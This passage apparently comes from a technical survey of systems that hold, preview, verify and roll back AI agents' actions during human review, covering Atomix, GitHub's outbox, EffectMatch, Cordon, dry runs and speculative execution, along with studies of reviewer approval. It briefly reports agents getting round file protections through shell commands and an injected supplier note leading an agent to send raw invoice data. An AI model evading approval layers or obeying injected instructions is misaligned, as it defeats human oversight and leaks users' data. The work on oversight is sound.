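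In the last row of the table, the adapter put email in the wrong class, so Atomix did not hold it and 300 of the 500 invalid emails went out. In a separate test of wrong classes, 17 of 200 irreversible effects were not held back. The two tests used different set-ups, so neither rate shows how often such a mistake would do harm in practice. An adapter can also make mistakes when listing what a call changes. Leaving something out led to 66 conflicting results in 200 trials, while listing too much led to none.

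A developer who is unsure about a tool should class it as irreversible and list its resources broadly. The agent may then wait longer or lack a result it needs, but the real system is safer.

Atomix also helped with faulty tools. In a test on 30 retail customer-service tasks, where each tool call had a 30% chance of a fault, the agent completed 17 tasks without leaving errors behind when it used Atomix. It completed 16 when restarted from a saved state instead, and at most two with any other method.

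### An outbox for external actions

GitHub Agentic Workflows stores an agent's external actions as requests in a list, called an outbox, and carries them out later. According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, the agent can read from GitHub but has no permission to change anything there. If it asks to open a pull request, the system only records the request. After the agent finishes, other programs check the recorded requests, and an AI model looks for leaked secrets and malicious code. If the model finds a threat, the workflow normally stops before making any changes. Otherwise, separate jobs with the necessary permissions carry out the requests.

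GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) defines what the agent receives while its request waits to be carried out. The gateway, the program that records the requests, first checks each one against fixed limits, such as a maximum of ten people mentioned in a comment. If a request breaks a limit, the gateway immediately returns an error, and the agent can correct the request. Otherwise, it immediately returns "success" as a placeholder. This is misleading because the later job may still reject the request or fail to carry it out.

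When the agent requests a new issue (an entry in GitHub's list of bugs and tasks), it can give the issue a temporary identifier and use that in later requests. For example, it can request a main issue and then several smaller ones linked to it. When the system creates the main issue, it replaces the temporary identifier with the real number. Until then, the agent can continue with any step that needs only a reference to the issue.

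A step that needs the real result cannot run in the same workflow, because the system creates nothing until the agent finishes. SSW's *chain agentic workflows together*, guidance from a software consultancy, tells developers to put such steps in a separate workflow. Even if every check took only a second, the agent would not receive the result during its run. The outbox mainly protects the real system, and it saves time only on work that doesn't need real results.

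For a 30-minute hold, an outbox would work better if it carried out each request on approval and sent the agent the result, like the non-blocking runtimes described earlier.

### Calls that bypass the staging layer

A staging layer affects only the calls that pass through it. Atomix covers only calls made through its adapters, so it has the same weakness as the approval rules for single tools described earlier. For example, a message sent with a command-line mail program goes out immediately.

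Agents do find ways around such protections. In 77 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, the protection covered an agent's built-in file tools but not shell commands. An agent barred from reading a file with the built-in tool could still print the file's contents with a shell command.

YoloFS avoids this for files by working below the programs, in the filesystem. The built-in tool and the shell command both have to go through the filesystem, and YoloFS handles them alike. Nothing similar exists for external services, which accept requests over the network from anyone with a valid password or key.

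GitHub's approach suits those services better. Its agent has no credentials for making changes, and a firewall limits which addresses it can reach. The agent cannot open a pull request by itself, whatever program it runs. Similarly, an agent that works on a database branch should have credentials to change only that branch.

### Effects that cannot commit together

A runtime can discard any number of held actions together, but committing them may fail partway through. Suppose a transaction contains a bank transfer and an email that announces it. On commit, Mohammadi and colleagues' Atomix releases them one after the other. If the transfer goes through but the mail server keeps failing, Atomix stops after a limited number of retries. This leaves a partial commit, in which one irreversible effect has happened and the other has not. Atomix records which effect happened so that a person can deal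 with the problem.

A runtime cannot solve this problem without support from the services involved. The usual solution is two-phase commit, in which each service first confirms that it is ready to carry out its part, and none proceeds until all have confirmed. Mail servers and most web services do not offer that first step.

GitHub's outbox is designed to allow partial commits. Each request succeeds or fails as a whole, but the system attempts every request in a batch even if earlier ones fail, then reports the results. If GitHub limits the rate of requests, the system retries after one, two and four minutes and then gives up. Rerunning the whole batch may be unsafe because, although adding the same label again has no effect, repeating a request to create an issue creates a second issue.

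The order of the actions can reduce the harm. Atomix releases held effects in the order the agent requested them, so the agent should request the transfer before the email. If the transfer fails, Atomix stops before sending an email about a payment that never happened. If the email fails instead, the payment has already gone through and someone can write to the recipient later.

The layout change has the same difficulty, because the runtime must both change the production table and release the adapted application. Whichever it does first, the old application will briefly run against the new table, or the new application against the old one. The agent can prepare for this during the hold by splitting the change into smaller ones. The first adds the two new columns and keeps the old one, so both versions of the application can run. After the new application has been working for a while, the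 agent can request separate approval to delete the old column.

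## What can a dry run or preview show before the commit?

While the layout change is on hold, the reviewer has to work out what it would do. The runtime can show them the text of the request, a prediction from a dry run, or the actual effect on a staged copy. For the layout change, the text is a database command, and the dry run produces a list of columns. A staged copy would contain the split names, so the reviewer could look up a customer who has only one name.

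### What the request text leaves out

A harmless-looking request can complete something the user has forbidden. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user allows both the tool and the recipient, and the file name looks ordinary, so the request alone gives a reviewer no reason to refuse.

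The text also omits how the receiving system responds. In *Beyond Approved Actions*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 38 pairs of tasks that looked identical before they ran, but one task in each pair had a hidden extra effect. GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as the reviewer, let 8 pairs through and held back 30, so it stopped 30 harmful actions and 30 harmless ones. A more careful reviewer with the same information could stop more harmful actions only by stopping more harmless ones too.

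### Dry runs in Terraform and Kubernetes

Terraform, made by HashiCorp, sets up servers and other infrastructure from a written description. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, the plan command reads the current state of the infrastructure, compares it with the description, and lists the changes that would make the two match. It does not carry them out.

A preview can reveal a consequence that is easy to miss in the request. In HashiCorp's tutorial *Create a Terraform plan*, the user sets a new value for one secret key. Terraform reports "1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy" because it can't update the affected resource in place and must delete and recreate it. That resource is only a randomly generated name, but replacing a database in the same way could destroy its data.

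The user can save a Terraform plan and apply it later, and Terraform then makes only the changes in the saved file. It does not ask for approval before applying a saved plan, so a runtime could show the plan to a reviewer and apply that same file if the reviewer agrees. The file may contain passwords in plain text, even if Terraform hides them on the screen, so the runtime should limit who can read it.

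Kubernetes, which manages programs running across many computers, offers two kinds of dry run. A local dry run never contacts the server, so it misses the server's own checks and changes. Kubernetes' *APIServer dry-run and kubectl diff* (2019) describes the server-side kind, in which the user sends the real request marked as a trial. The server fills in default values, makes any automatic changes and checks the result, then returns the finished object without storing it. The `kubectl diff` command compares that object with the live one and shows only the differences.

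### A provisional result for the agent

A dry run can also help the agent keep working during the hold. Terraform can export a plan as structured data, including the planned settings of each resource. HashiCorp's tools use these settings to check that the resource complies with company policies and to estimate its cost before it exists. An agent could use a planned server's settings to write the configuration for a program that will run on it. For the layout change, the agent could start drafting the application code if a dry run returned the names and types of the new columns.

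Some values don't exist until the action runs. In HashiCorp's tutorial, the new server gets its identifier only when Terraform creates the server. The plan marks such values as unknown, and a runtime could give the agent placeholders for them. Kubernetes' server-side dry run, as designed in *KEP-576* (2018), leaves an object's unique identifier and any generated name empty, because the real run would produce different ones.

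Dry runs also do not build on one another. If the agent dry-runs the creation of a Kubernetes object and then dry-runs an update to it, the update returns a "not found" error because the server never stored the object. On a staged copy, the update would find the object. A dry run is therefore enough for drafting one or two dependent steps, but testing a longer sequence requires staging.

### Where dry runs fail

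Many tools have no dry-run mode. For an email this matters little, because the draft shows the reviewer nearly everything the recipient will see. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, almost all participants were dissatisfied with a task in which the agent sent an email without showing it to them first. The students did not want interruptions while the agent searched for files. According to the study, previews also slow the agent down, and previewing every step may be impractical where steps depend on earlier results.

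Even a good dry run can miss side effects. A Kubernetes server may call webhooks, outside programs that check or alter a request, and some webhooks also change things elsewhere. According to Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control*, a webhook must skip those changes during a dry run, and its configuration must declare that it does so. Without the declaration, the server rejects the dry run. This rule keeps a dry run from changing anything real, but the reviewer sees only the finished object, not what the webhook will change elsewhere when the request runs for real.

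The real result can also differ from the preview. HashiCorp's *Provider produced inconsistent result after apply* describes an error in which Terraform creates or updates a resource but cannot find it when it checks afterwards, often because the cloud service takes time to make the change visible everywhere. A preview also goes out of date if someone else changes the system before the action runs.

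### How EffectMatch checks the actual effect

Zhang and colleagues' runtime, EffectMatch, compares what an operation did with what someone approved. In their example, an agent processes an invoice, and the application approves one change, from "pending" to "paid". The agent's command makes that change, but it also sets off a trigger (a rule the database runs automatically) that adds a notification nobody approved. The database reports success, so an ordinary runtime would accept the result.

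With EffectMatch, the application first lists the approved changes, A, using the user's request, the current data and its business rules. The agent does not help write the list, because it would then be checking its own work. EffectMatch then looks for every route by which the command could make a lasting change. If it finds a route it can neither observe nor block, it does not start.

Next, EffectMatch runs the command in a database transaction that it keeps open, so that the database can still undo everything. It records every write to the tables involved, including writes made by triggers. These observed changes are E. EffectMatch then classifies the result:

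- **exact**, if the record is complete and E = A;
- **diverged**, if the record is complete and E ≠ A;
- **indeterminate**, if EffectMatch cannot establish that the record is complete.

For invoice 4711, E contains the approved change plus the notification, so the result has diverged. EffectMatch rolls back both writes and saves the rejection. Dependent steps, such as reconciling the accounts, then stay blocked even if the runtime restarts. If the result had been exact, EffectMatch would have committed the same transaction it had just checked and would have released the dependent steps.

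Many remote services can't hold a change open like this. If EffectMatch controls the only access to a service, it builds the request from A so that the agent can't add anything, then reads back the result. Otherwise, it limits the requests that pass through it and checks whatever evidence the service provides. In both cases, a mismatch blocks dependent steps but doesn't undo the change.

EffectMatch's PostgreSQL version locks the tables it is checking until it commits or rolls back, so holding its transaction open for a 30-minute review would stop other programs from updating the customer records. The reviewer should therefore decide first, using a dry run or a database branch, and EffectMatch can check the real operation after approval. That check added a median of about one millisecond in 18 business tasks, and checking the routes for lasting changes raised the time for a small database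 operation from 13 to 29 milliseconds.

### Tests of EffectMatch

Zhang and colleagues worked out the approved changes in advance for three database tasks and 12 business tasks, such as cancelling the unshipped items in an order. They then introduced faults, including missing writes and altered values, and ran each case three times. EffectMatch rejected all 27 faulty results in the database tasks and all 117 in the business tasks, and committed every correct result. AgentSpec, which checks the commands themselves, let all 27 database faults through because the faults did not change the commands.

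A larger test covered 206 business tasks, again with three runs of each. One comparison method discarded a task's changes whenever a tool reported an error.

| Result saved, out of 618 runs | No checks | Discard on tool error | EffectMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct result, no fault introduced | 618 | 597 | 618 |
| Wrong result after a missing write | 354 | 138 | 0 |
| Wrong result after a repeated write | 138 | 138 | 0 |

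There were fewer than 618 wrong results because a missing or repeated write did not always affect the final state, and EffectMatch accepted the runs where it didn't. Discarding changes after every tool error also lost 21 correct results, in tasks where the agent had recovered from the error.

In the larger test, the approved result came from an earlier correct run of the same task, so the test shows that the comparison works but not how well people can specify the right result beforehand. Because the researchers chose the faults, the figures also don't show how often approved actions have hidden effects in practice. EffectMatch needs a complete record to work. When Zhang and colleagues left the extra write out of the record, EffectMatch committed the wrong result in all 20 runs.

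EffectMatch also ran with three live agent set-ups on six tasks and saved the correct result in 51 of 54 runs. The other three runs succeeded when repeated, after a correction to how the software triggered the final check.

Writing A is probably the hardest part for a developer. To check the split names in the running example, the developer would need a separate, trusted way to split each customer's name correctly. EffectMatch also allows a coarser comparison, which checks only that the command made the expected number of writes to the expected tables. That would catch an unwanted notification but miss a surname in the wrong column.

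### Do previews improve decisions?

A preview helps only if the reviewer reads it. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Careful code reviewers were not clearly less likely to do this. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% said they often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not.

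In the survey, developers who inspected diffs, which show code changes line by line, less often approved four types of action without close review. These included destructive commands and changes to databases or production settings. Diffs may give developers something concrete to check, or careful developers may both inspect diffs and review actions closely. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations. Approving a familiar, low-risk action without close review can also be reasonable.

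Wu and colleagues also hypothesize that previewing an action's effects would lead to closer review and better decisions, but they leave testing this to future studies.

The experiment by Hossain and colleagues comes closest to a test. They split 80 volunteers into four groups, each with a different approval screen. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them on requests that broke the user's instructions. The most elaborate screen quoted those instructions, showed the exact action, and described its consequence in plain words, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. It did not show whether the action broke the instructions.

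| Information on the screen | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact inputs | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Inputs, instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the consequence may have reduced unsafe approvals further. After statistical adjustment, the difference between the last two screens was a 7.9-percentage-point reduction, but the plausible range ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. When a violation depended on several earlier steps, each screen led to 7 unsafe approvals out of 30.

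These results give Wu and colleagues' hypothesis some support, but it is indirect because the screens described where data had come from and where it would go, and none showed the output of a dry run. The consequence statements were also correct, whereas Hossain and colleagues' automatic monitor detected only 89.2% of violations in a separate test. A reviewer who trusts such statements may miss the violations that the monitor doesn't detect.

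### One large review or many small prompts?

Staging lets a runtime replace dozens of prompts with a single review at the end. There is good evidence that long series of prompts work badly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from 93% in the company's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Most of the commands are probably safe, so a high approval rate alone does not prove that users are careless.

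In a controlled experiment, Anthropic had a research firm hire 1,053 professional testers for what they thought was a coding study. At one point in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

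That decline fits another hypothesis from Wu and colleagues, that people review less closely as requests accumulate. But testers who reached 50 prompts may have been faster, less careful workers from the start. The testers also worked in a practice environment, with nothing of their own to lose. Anthropic published the figures to justify replacing most prompts with an automatic classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and the layout change is one of those.

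Hossain and colleagues' volunteers did much better, refusing 45% of unsafe requests even with the plainest screen. The two experiments differ in many ways, but one likely reason is that half of the requests the volunteers saw were unsafe, while the testers saw one dangerous command among many routine ones. Reviewers may therefore check each action more carefully if the runtime holds only the few with serious consequences.

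Saving everything for one final review can make that review harder. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 55% of developers found large or multi-file changes difficult to review, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce. Half said they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

A late review also finds mistakes late. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) watched eight people supervise agents. The participants commonly checked the result, looked for the first error, corrected it, and had the agent redo everything after it. Frequent checks take up the person's time, while rare ones leave more work to redo. Zhou and colleagues modeled this trade-off to choose the checkpoints with the lowest expected total time.

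A study with 48 people then tested the model. Each person supervised agents both with intermediate checks and with a single check at the end. Intermediate checks cut the time per task by 13.5%, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. The study measured time on tasks where people repaired the agent's mistakes, so it does not show which method catches more of the dangerous actions. The best spacing between checks depends on how often the agent errs, so today's more reliable agents would need fewer checks.

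Anthropic's data also weakly support medium-sized reviews. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of single permission prompts. They may reject plans mainly because they want a different approach, but they are evidently reading them. None of these studies directly compared one large review of staged changes with many small prompts.

Until someone makes that comparison, it seems sensible to group related changes and keep any irreversible step separate. The layout change suits this approach because the agent can split it into smaller steps. The reviewer could check the new columns using a sample of the split names from a database branch, and the adapted application using its test results and a diff. Before approving the deletion of the old column, the reviewer could check whether anything still used it.

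## Can an agent build on an action that has not been approved?

At minute 22, the agent in the running example has no independent work left, and the reviewer's decision is still 18 minutes away. It can use that time to work speculatively, adapting the application to the new layout on a database branch that already has it. The agent keeps the code if the reviewer approves the change and discards it if not.

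### Time saved on approval

By minute 40 the agent has done 18 of the 20 minutes of dependent work. If the action is approved then, the agent needs two more minutes, so the task ends at minute 42 instead of minute 60. A single agent can't finish any sooner, because it has been busy from the start.

A refusal wastes the 18 minutes. Suppose the agent then leaves the table unchanged and splits each name inside the application, which needs no second hold and also takes 20 minutes. The task ends at minute 60, the same as if the agent had waited for the refusal without working.

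If p is the probability of approval, the expected finishing time is

42p + 60(1 − p) = 60 − 18p

At a 90% approval rate, the weighted average is 43.8 minutes. *Optimizing Agentic Language Model Inference via Speculative Tool Calls* (Nichols, Jekel and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar average for tool calls that start early.

If the action is approved, speculative work saves the smaller of H − I and D, where D is the length of the dependent work. A longer hold therefore can't raise the saving above D, which is 20 minutes here, even if the reviewer takes all day.

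The calculation assumes that the branch behaves exactly like production and that neither transferring the work nor cleaning up takes any time. Suppose instead that the agent spends 3 minutes retesting its code after an approval and 10 minutes cleaning up after a refusal:

| Method | Approved | Refused | Expected at 90% approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait once the independent work is done | 60 min | 60 min | 60 min |
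| Speculative work, no extra costs | 42 min | 60 min | 43.8 min |
| Speculative work, with retesting and clean-up | 45 min | 70 min | 47.5 min |

With these costs, speculative work saves time only if the reviewer approves more than 40% of requests.

An inaccurate copy does more harm. If inaccuracies in the branch mislead the agent in a fifth of approved cases and it has to redo all the dependent work, the expected time, excluding the other overheads, rises from 43.8 to 47.0 minutes. This assumes the agent notices the difference. If its tests miss it, faulty code reaches customers.

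The approval rate depends on what people are reviewing. By the formula without extra costs, the 97% approval rate that Anthropic reports for single permission prompts would give 42.5 minutes, and the 61% rate for plans would give 49.0 minutes. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests by 400 people. Reviewers approved 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviewing period and 36.8% in the later half, but most of the other reviews only left comments and were not refusals. A team should measure its own approval rate for the kind of action it holds before assuming 90%.

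### TomasuLLM

Two research systems, TomasuLLM and AOSpec, run an agent's later steps early by predicting which tool call the agent will make or what a call will return. Neither predicts a reviewer's decision, and no reviewer refuses an action in their tests.

Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *TomasuLLM*, try to reduce the time coding agents spend waiting for slow tools. While a tool runs, one small model predicts the agent's next call. A second model predicts that call's result, so the first can predict the call after it. The runtime runs each predicted call in an isolated copy of the workspace and records what the call reads and changes.

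When the agent makes its real call, the runtime checks the record. The call must match the guess, the files it read must still be current, and its recorded result and changes must still be valid. If all three conditions hold, the agent gets the finished result immediately. Otherwise, the runtime discards the copy and runs the call normally. If only the guess about a call's result was wrong, the runtime keeps the real result and discards only the later calls that relied on the guess. Calls may finish in any order, but their results take effect in the order the agent requests them, as in the processors described earlier.

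Some calls have to wait. For example, a test that contacts a server can't run until the server has restarted with the new code, so TomasuLLM prepares the copy and holds the test until then. When the researchers let such tests run without waiting, the number of reruns rose from 2.2 to 12.4 per task. Holding every call that a pending change might affect was even slower.

They compared TomasuLLM with the same agent working one step at a time:

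| Test | Tasks | Average speedup |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 100 | 1.31× |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 28 | 1.35× |
| SWE-Marathon (long programming projects) | 18 | 1.27× |

Seven of the SWE-Marathon tasks reached a six-hour limit, so for those the researchers compared how long each version took to complete the same number of calls. Speedups on individual tasks ranged from 1.03 to 2.07 times and were largest on tasks where tool calls took most of the time. On SWE-bench Verified, the agent solved 41.7% of tasks both with and without TomasuLLM.

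An audit of 4,010 records found no case where TomasuLLM accepted a result it should have rejected. The researchers also planted 20 hidden dependencies, such as a file that changed after a call had read it, and none led to a wrong result.

### AOSpec

In *AOSPEC*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) combine predicted results with predicted actions. While a tool runs, a small model predicts its output and the agent continues from that prediction. The runtime keeps the agent's continuation only if the real output is identical to the predicted one.

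Some outputs, such as the scores from training a model, are impossible to predict. For these, AOSpec guesses a slow call that the agent may make later and runs it early in an isolated copy. It uses the result only if the agent makes exactly that call and the real files are in the same state as when the copy was made.

This rule avoids having to guess a whole chain of calls. In the recorded runs that Chen and colleagues examined, guesses were right 20.9% of the time for one step but only 1.2% of the time for five steps in a row. AOSpec can skip the calls in between as long as they leave the files unchanged. But distant calls are still hard to guess. Even with 32 guesses, AOSpec identified a call ten steps ahead only 7.7% of the time.

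Chen and colleagues tested AOSpec by replaying recorded runs from nine combinations of agent software and model on Terminal-Bench 2.0. They varied the model's writing speed, measured in milliseconds per token (a word or part of a word). AOSpec cut the average total time by 11.8% at 20 milliseconds per token and by 32.5% at 1 millisecond, because faster models spend a larger share of their time waiting for tools. Replaying fixed runs makes the comparison fair, but it cannot show whether using AOSpec would change what an agent does.

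The check on the environment covers only files. AOSpec excludes other inputs and effects, and it never runs a call early if it cannot isolate that call's effects.

### Guessing a decision instead of a tool call

Approval should be easier to guess than a tool call, because a reviewer usually says yes or no and the agent already knows what it has requested. *Speculate with Memory* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that also works while an agent waits for a customer's reply. Its best accuracy ranged from 17% to 40% across six benchmarks, because each prediction had to match an action or a result exactly.

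If the reviewer approves a held action, the agent can keep all the work that depends on it, however many steps that work contains. The chance of keeping the work falls only if it also depends on other held actions. If three independent decisions each have a 90% chance of approval, the chance that the reviewer approves all three is 73%.

Fareed (2026), in *Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows*, distinguishes guessing a step's output from assuming that a finished output will pass a check. Speculative work during a hold is closer to the second. Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Sherlock*, built a system that works this way, with later steps using a step's output while other language models check it in the background. If a checker changes the output, Sherlock may have to return to the last verified step and rerun the later ones. Running later steps during the checks cut the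 average time until all checks were complete by 22%, 31% and 49% on three benchmarks.

Sherlock's checkers supply a corrected output, whereas a reviewer may refuse an action without suggesting another. If the reviewer instead approves a slightly different layout change, the agent has to decide how much of its work to keep. For some kinds of task, Sherlock keeps later steps if the corrected text closely resembles the original. For code and mathematics it always redoes them, because similar wording predicted equivalent answers no better than chance. The agent should therefore rerun its tests after any edit to the layout change, even one that looks minor.

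SpecAgent, the system described in *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), stops at a held action instead of working past it. A small model carries out read-only steps until it reaches the first action that would change something. A larger model then reviews those steps and the held action together. On airline customer-service tasks, SpecAgent succeeded as often as the larger model alone (86.0%) and took 126 seconds per task instead of 305. Stopping adds little delay when a model reviews the action, but in the running example it would add 18 minutes.

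The methods of TomasuLLM and AOSpec apply to held actions better than their speedups do, because the speedups come from much shorter waits. A runtime can isolate the speculative work, check it before accepting it and rerun only the outdated parts. TomasuLLM's check suits a long hold better than AOSpec's, because customers may add records throughout the 30-minute hold and AOSpec's rule would invalidate the work after any change to the original state. A check modelled on TomasuLLM's could keep application code that relied only on column names and types, though a developer would have to extend it from files to database tables.

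TomasuLLM also never runs guessed file edits, because its small model would have to invent the text. This restriction does not apply during a hold, because the main agent writes the edits itself.

### Wasted computation

Guessing calls wastes computation. With TomasuLLM, only 42% of the guessed calls that the runtime started were usable. The guessing models used 1,480 seconds of GPU time per task, almost as much as the main agent's 1,640, and the isolated copies raised CPU time by 56%.

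A hold with a high approval rate should waste less. At 90%, the agent in the running example discards an average of 1.8 minutes of work per hold. Fareed gives a rule for deciding whether such a risk is worthwhile:

expected value = P × value of the time saved − (1 − P) × cost of the speculative work

P is the probability that the work proves useful. At $100 an hour, one of Fareed's example rates, the 18 minutes are worth $30. If the speculative work costs $5 in model fees, its expected value at 90% approval is $26.50. Fareed's most cautious setting requires the expected value to at least equal the cost, which here means an approval rate of at least 29%. But if nobody needs the application before morning, finishing 18 minutes sooner has no value and the fees are wasted.

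### Errors built on a wrong guess

If one step is wrong, later steps may rest on a false premise even if each looks sensible. SpecAgent therefore discards everything after the first step its reviewer rejects. TomasuLLM's tests show that software can catch many such errors when it has a full record of what each step read.

However, discarding files does not remove the work from the model's conversation. After a refusal, the agent still has 18 minutes of messages about a table with two new columns. It may refer to those columns by mistake or keep trying to make its original plan work.

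Some indirect evidence for the second problem comes from *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026), which gave search agents a history of failed searches and compared them with agents given neutral material. The comparison suggests that dead-end work can make an agent less likely to change strategy, beyond the effect of a longer conversation. The effect varied by model and was close to zero for one. The experiment involved failed searches, so it does not show how agents respond when a person refuses an action.

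### Effects that cannot be copied

Fareed allows a step to run speculatively only if it has no outside effects, can be repeated without changing the final state, or has effects that the runtime can hold back until the guess proves right. An email that goes out immediately fails all three tests, however much time it might save. The other systems have similar limits. Li and colleagues' system starts only read-only actions early, and TomasuLLM keeps the normal order for network messages and other effects it cannot isolate.

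Such calls may be a small part of ordinary programming. TomasuLLM had 4,010 records in its audit and only 390 more from calls that it could not run early. These calls are probably more common among held actions, because actions are often held for their effects on the outside world. For example, an agent cannot learn from a copy how a supplier will reply to a held message.

Some actions should not run even on a copy. If the reviewer is deciding whether the agent may read customers' medical records, letting the agent read a copy of them would defeat the purpose of the hold.

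### Pressure to approve finished work

In the running example, if the agent does no speculative work, the task ends at minute 60 whatever the reviewer decides. If the agent does work speculatively, the task ends 18 minutes later after a refusal than after an approval. That delay is a reason to approve, but a small one compared with the damage a bad change could do to a live table. The finished work could sway the reviewer more than the delay justifies.

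Psychologists call this the sunk-cost effect, in which people continue with a worse option because someone has already spent money or effort on it. *The Interpersonal Sunk-Cost Effect* reports eight experiments with 6,076 people, whose choices changed in response to what others had spent. The effect did not depend on how close they were to the other person or whether that person would learn of their choice.

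*Evidence for an Interpersonal Sunk Cost Effect in the absence of Waste* reports, from four experiments with 1,481 people, that another person's effort can have this effect even when it isn't wasted. So telling a reviewer that the agent could reuse its code elsewhere might not remove the pressure.

It is less clear whether people respond this way to a machine's effort. In *The perception of a robot partner's effort elicits a sense of commitment* (Szekely, Powell and colleagues, 2019), people played an increasingly boring computer game with what they believed was a robot partner, and they played longer when the robot seemed to be making an effort. In a similar experiment, people who knew their partner was an algorithm showed no such effect. None of these experiments involved approving an agent's actions, so the pressure on reviewers is plausible but unproven.

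A program that approves actions may be less susceptible to the sunk-cost effect than a human reviewer. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) found almost no such effect in the language model gpt-oss-120B under any of 12 conditions, compared with an effect of about 35 percentage points in people. But the test prompts explicitly included the information that continuing had poor prospects, which a real approval request would rarely include.

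Finished work can also help the reviewer, because tests on the branch may reveal a fault in the layout change. The runtime could show the reviewer those results without showing how long the agent has worked or how much code it has written.

A team should also be careful about doing more speculative work just because its approval rate is rising. Among the reviewers that Yu, Jia and colleagues studied, approvals rose with experience while the number of comments per review fell by 22%. The agents' code may have improved, or the reviewers may have been checking it less closely. In the second case, speculative work would save more time because reviewers were missing more mistakes.

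## What is undone when the held action is refused?

Suppose the reviewer refuses the layout change at minute 40. The production table needs no repair, because the change never ran there. But the agent has kept working since it made the request, and it spent the last 18 minutes adapting the application to a layout that will not exist. The runtime has to remove or repair whatever relied on the change, keep the rest, and tell the agent the current state.

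### Tracing the refusal

The runtime records the refusal, then follows the dependency graph from the refused request to everything that relied on it.

| Work | Link to the layout change | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Queued call to save the recovery instructions | Needs the backup's identifier, which the change would have returned | The runtime cancels it |
| Queued email about the old column | Announces a change that will not happen | The runtime cancels it |
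| Database branch with the new columns | Contains the change | The runtime deletes it |
| Adapted application code | Reads the new columns | The agent discards it, apart from any unrelated fixes |
| Documentation and unrelated tests | None | The agent keeps them |

The agent has to sort some of this work manually. While adapting the application, it may have fixed an old bug in the same file. If it committed that fix separately in Git, it can easily keep it. Otherwise, it has to extract the fix from the discarded code and test it again. It also has to remove any mention of the new columns from the documentation.

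A simpler method is to undo everything after a certain point. *Revisable by Design* does this when a user changes their mind partway through a task. The software finds the earliest action that conflicts with the new instructions, undoes the work from there on and continues. In tests with simulated tools, the results scored 3.07 out of 5, close to the 3.17 for restarting. The agent threw away an average of 0.78 finished actions per run, compared with 11.41 for a restart.

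That rule suits an agent whose steps follow one another. Here, cutting at the request in minute 10 would also throw away the documentation. Cutting at minute 22, when the speculative work began, would avoid this because the agent had finished its independent work by then. If the agent had alternated between independent and speculative work, no single cut would separate them, and the runtime would need the graph.

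### How Cordon stages and aborts a task

*Cordon* describes a runtime that keeps such a record and can discard all of a task's changes at once. It intercepts each tool call after the inputs are known but before the call takes effect, and groups each task's calls into a transaction.

In the paper's main example, an agent investigates an outage. It reads logs that contain an API key (a password that programs use), summarises them, writes a note on how to fix the fault, and prepares a Slack message for the engineers on call. Each step is reasonable, but the message could expose the key to everyone in the channel.

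Cordon handles the task in three phases. In the first, prepare, it writes file changes to a private view of the workspace, called shadow state, which the agent's later reads also use. It puts the Slack message in an outbox with its destination, an idempotency key and a note of whether it still needs approval.

During this phase, Cordon also records which results influenced which others. It gives the log, the summary and the message their own identifiers and links them in that order, forming a lineage graph. The links remain even if the summary shares no words with the log, so rewording a secret does not hide its origin.

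In the validate phase, Cordon checks the whole transaction before anything takes effect. The paper states the condition for a commit as:

commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, C) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D)

T is the transaction, and C is the user's current intent, the agent's authority and the system's policy. E is the set of external effects, and W and D are the local writes and deletions. In words, Cordon may commit only if the transaction passes its checks, no external effect has left the outbox, and Cordon can still restore everything the agent wrote or deleted. In the example, the path from the log to the message breaks the rule about secrets.

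In its last phase, Cordon either commits or aborts. If a reviewer refuses or a request expires, it aborts: it discards the shadow state, cancels the messages and keeps a record for later audit. If it commits, it moves the file changes into the real workspace and releases the messages.

Cordon can also recover from a crash. Before committing, it saves a list of the staged changes and pending messages, which it uses after a restart to finish the commit or roll it back. If the crash happened partway through a command, Cordon flags the command for manual review because it can't determine how far the command got. It does not resend a message that may already have been sent unless it has evidence that the first attempt failed.

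Cordon uses the lineage graph to decide whether to commit, but it rolls back whole transactions, which is awkward for long holds. If the documentation and the layout change belonged to the same transaction, a refusal would discard both. To keep independent work, a developer would need to put it in a separate transaction. The layout change would also need a database branch, because Cordon's shadow state covers mainly files.

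### Tests of Cordon

To measure rollback, the researchers compared Cordon with three ways of restoring files in Git. They scripted five tasks in which an agent takes a bad step, and ran 15 trials per method. In each trial, the method had to undo the step and pass a check that the task could resume.

| Method | Median rollback time | Median differences left | Trials resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cordon | 4.17 ms | 0 | 15 of 15 |
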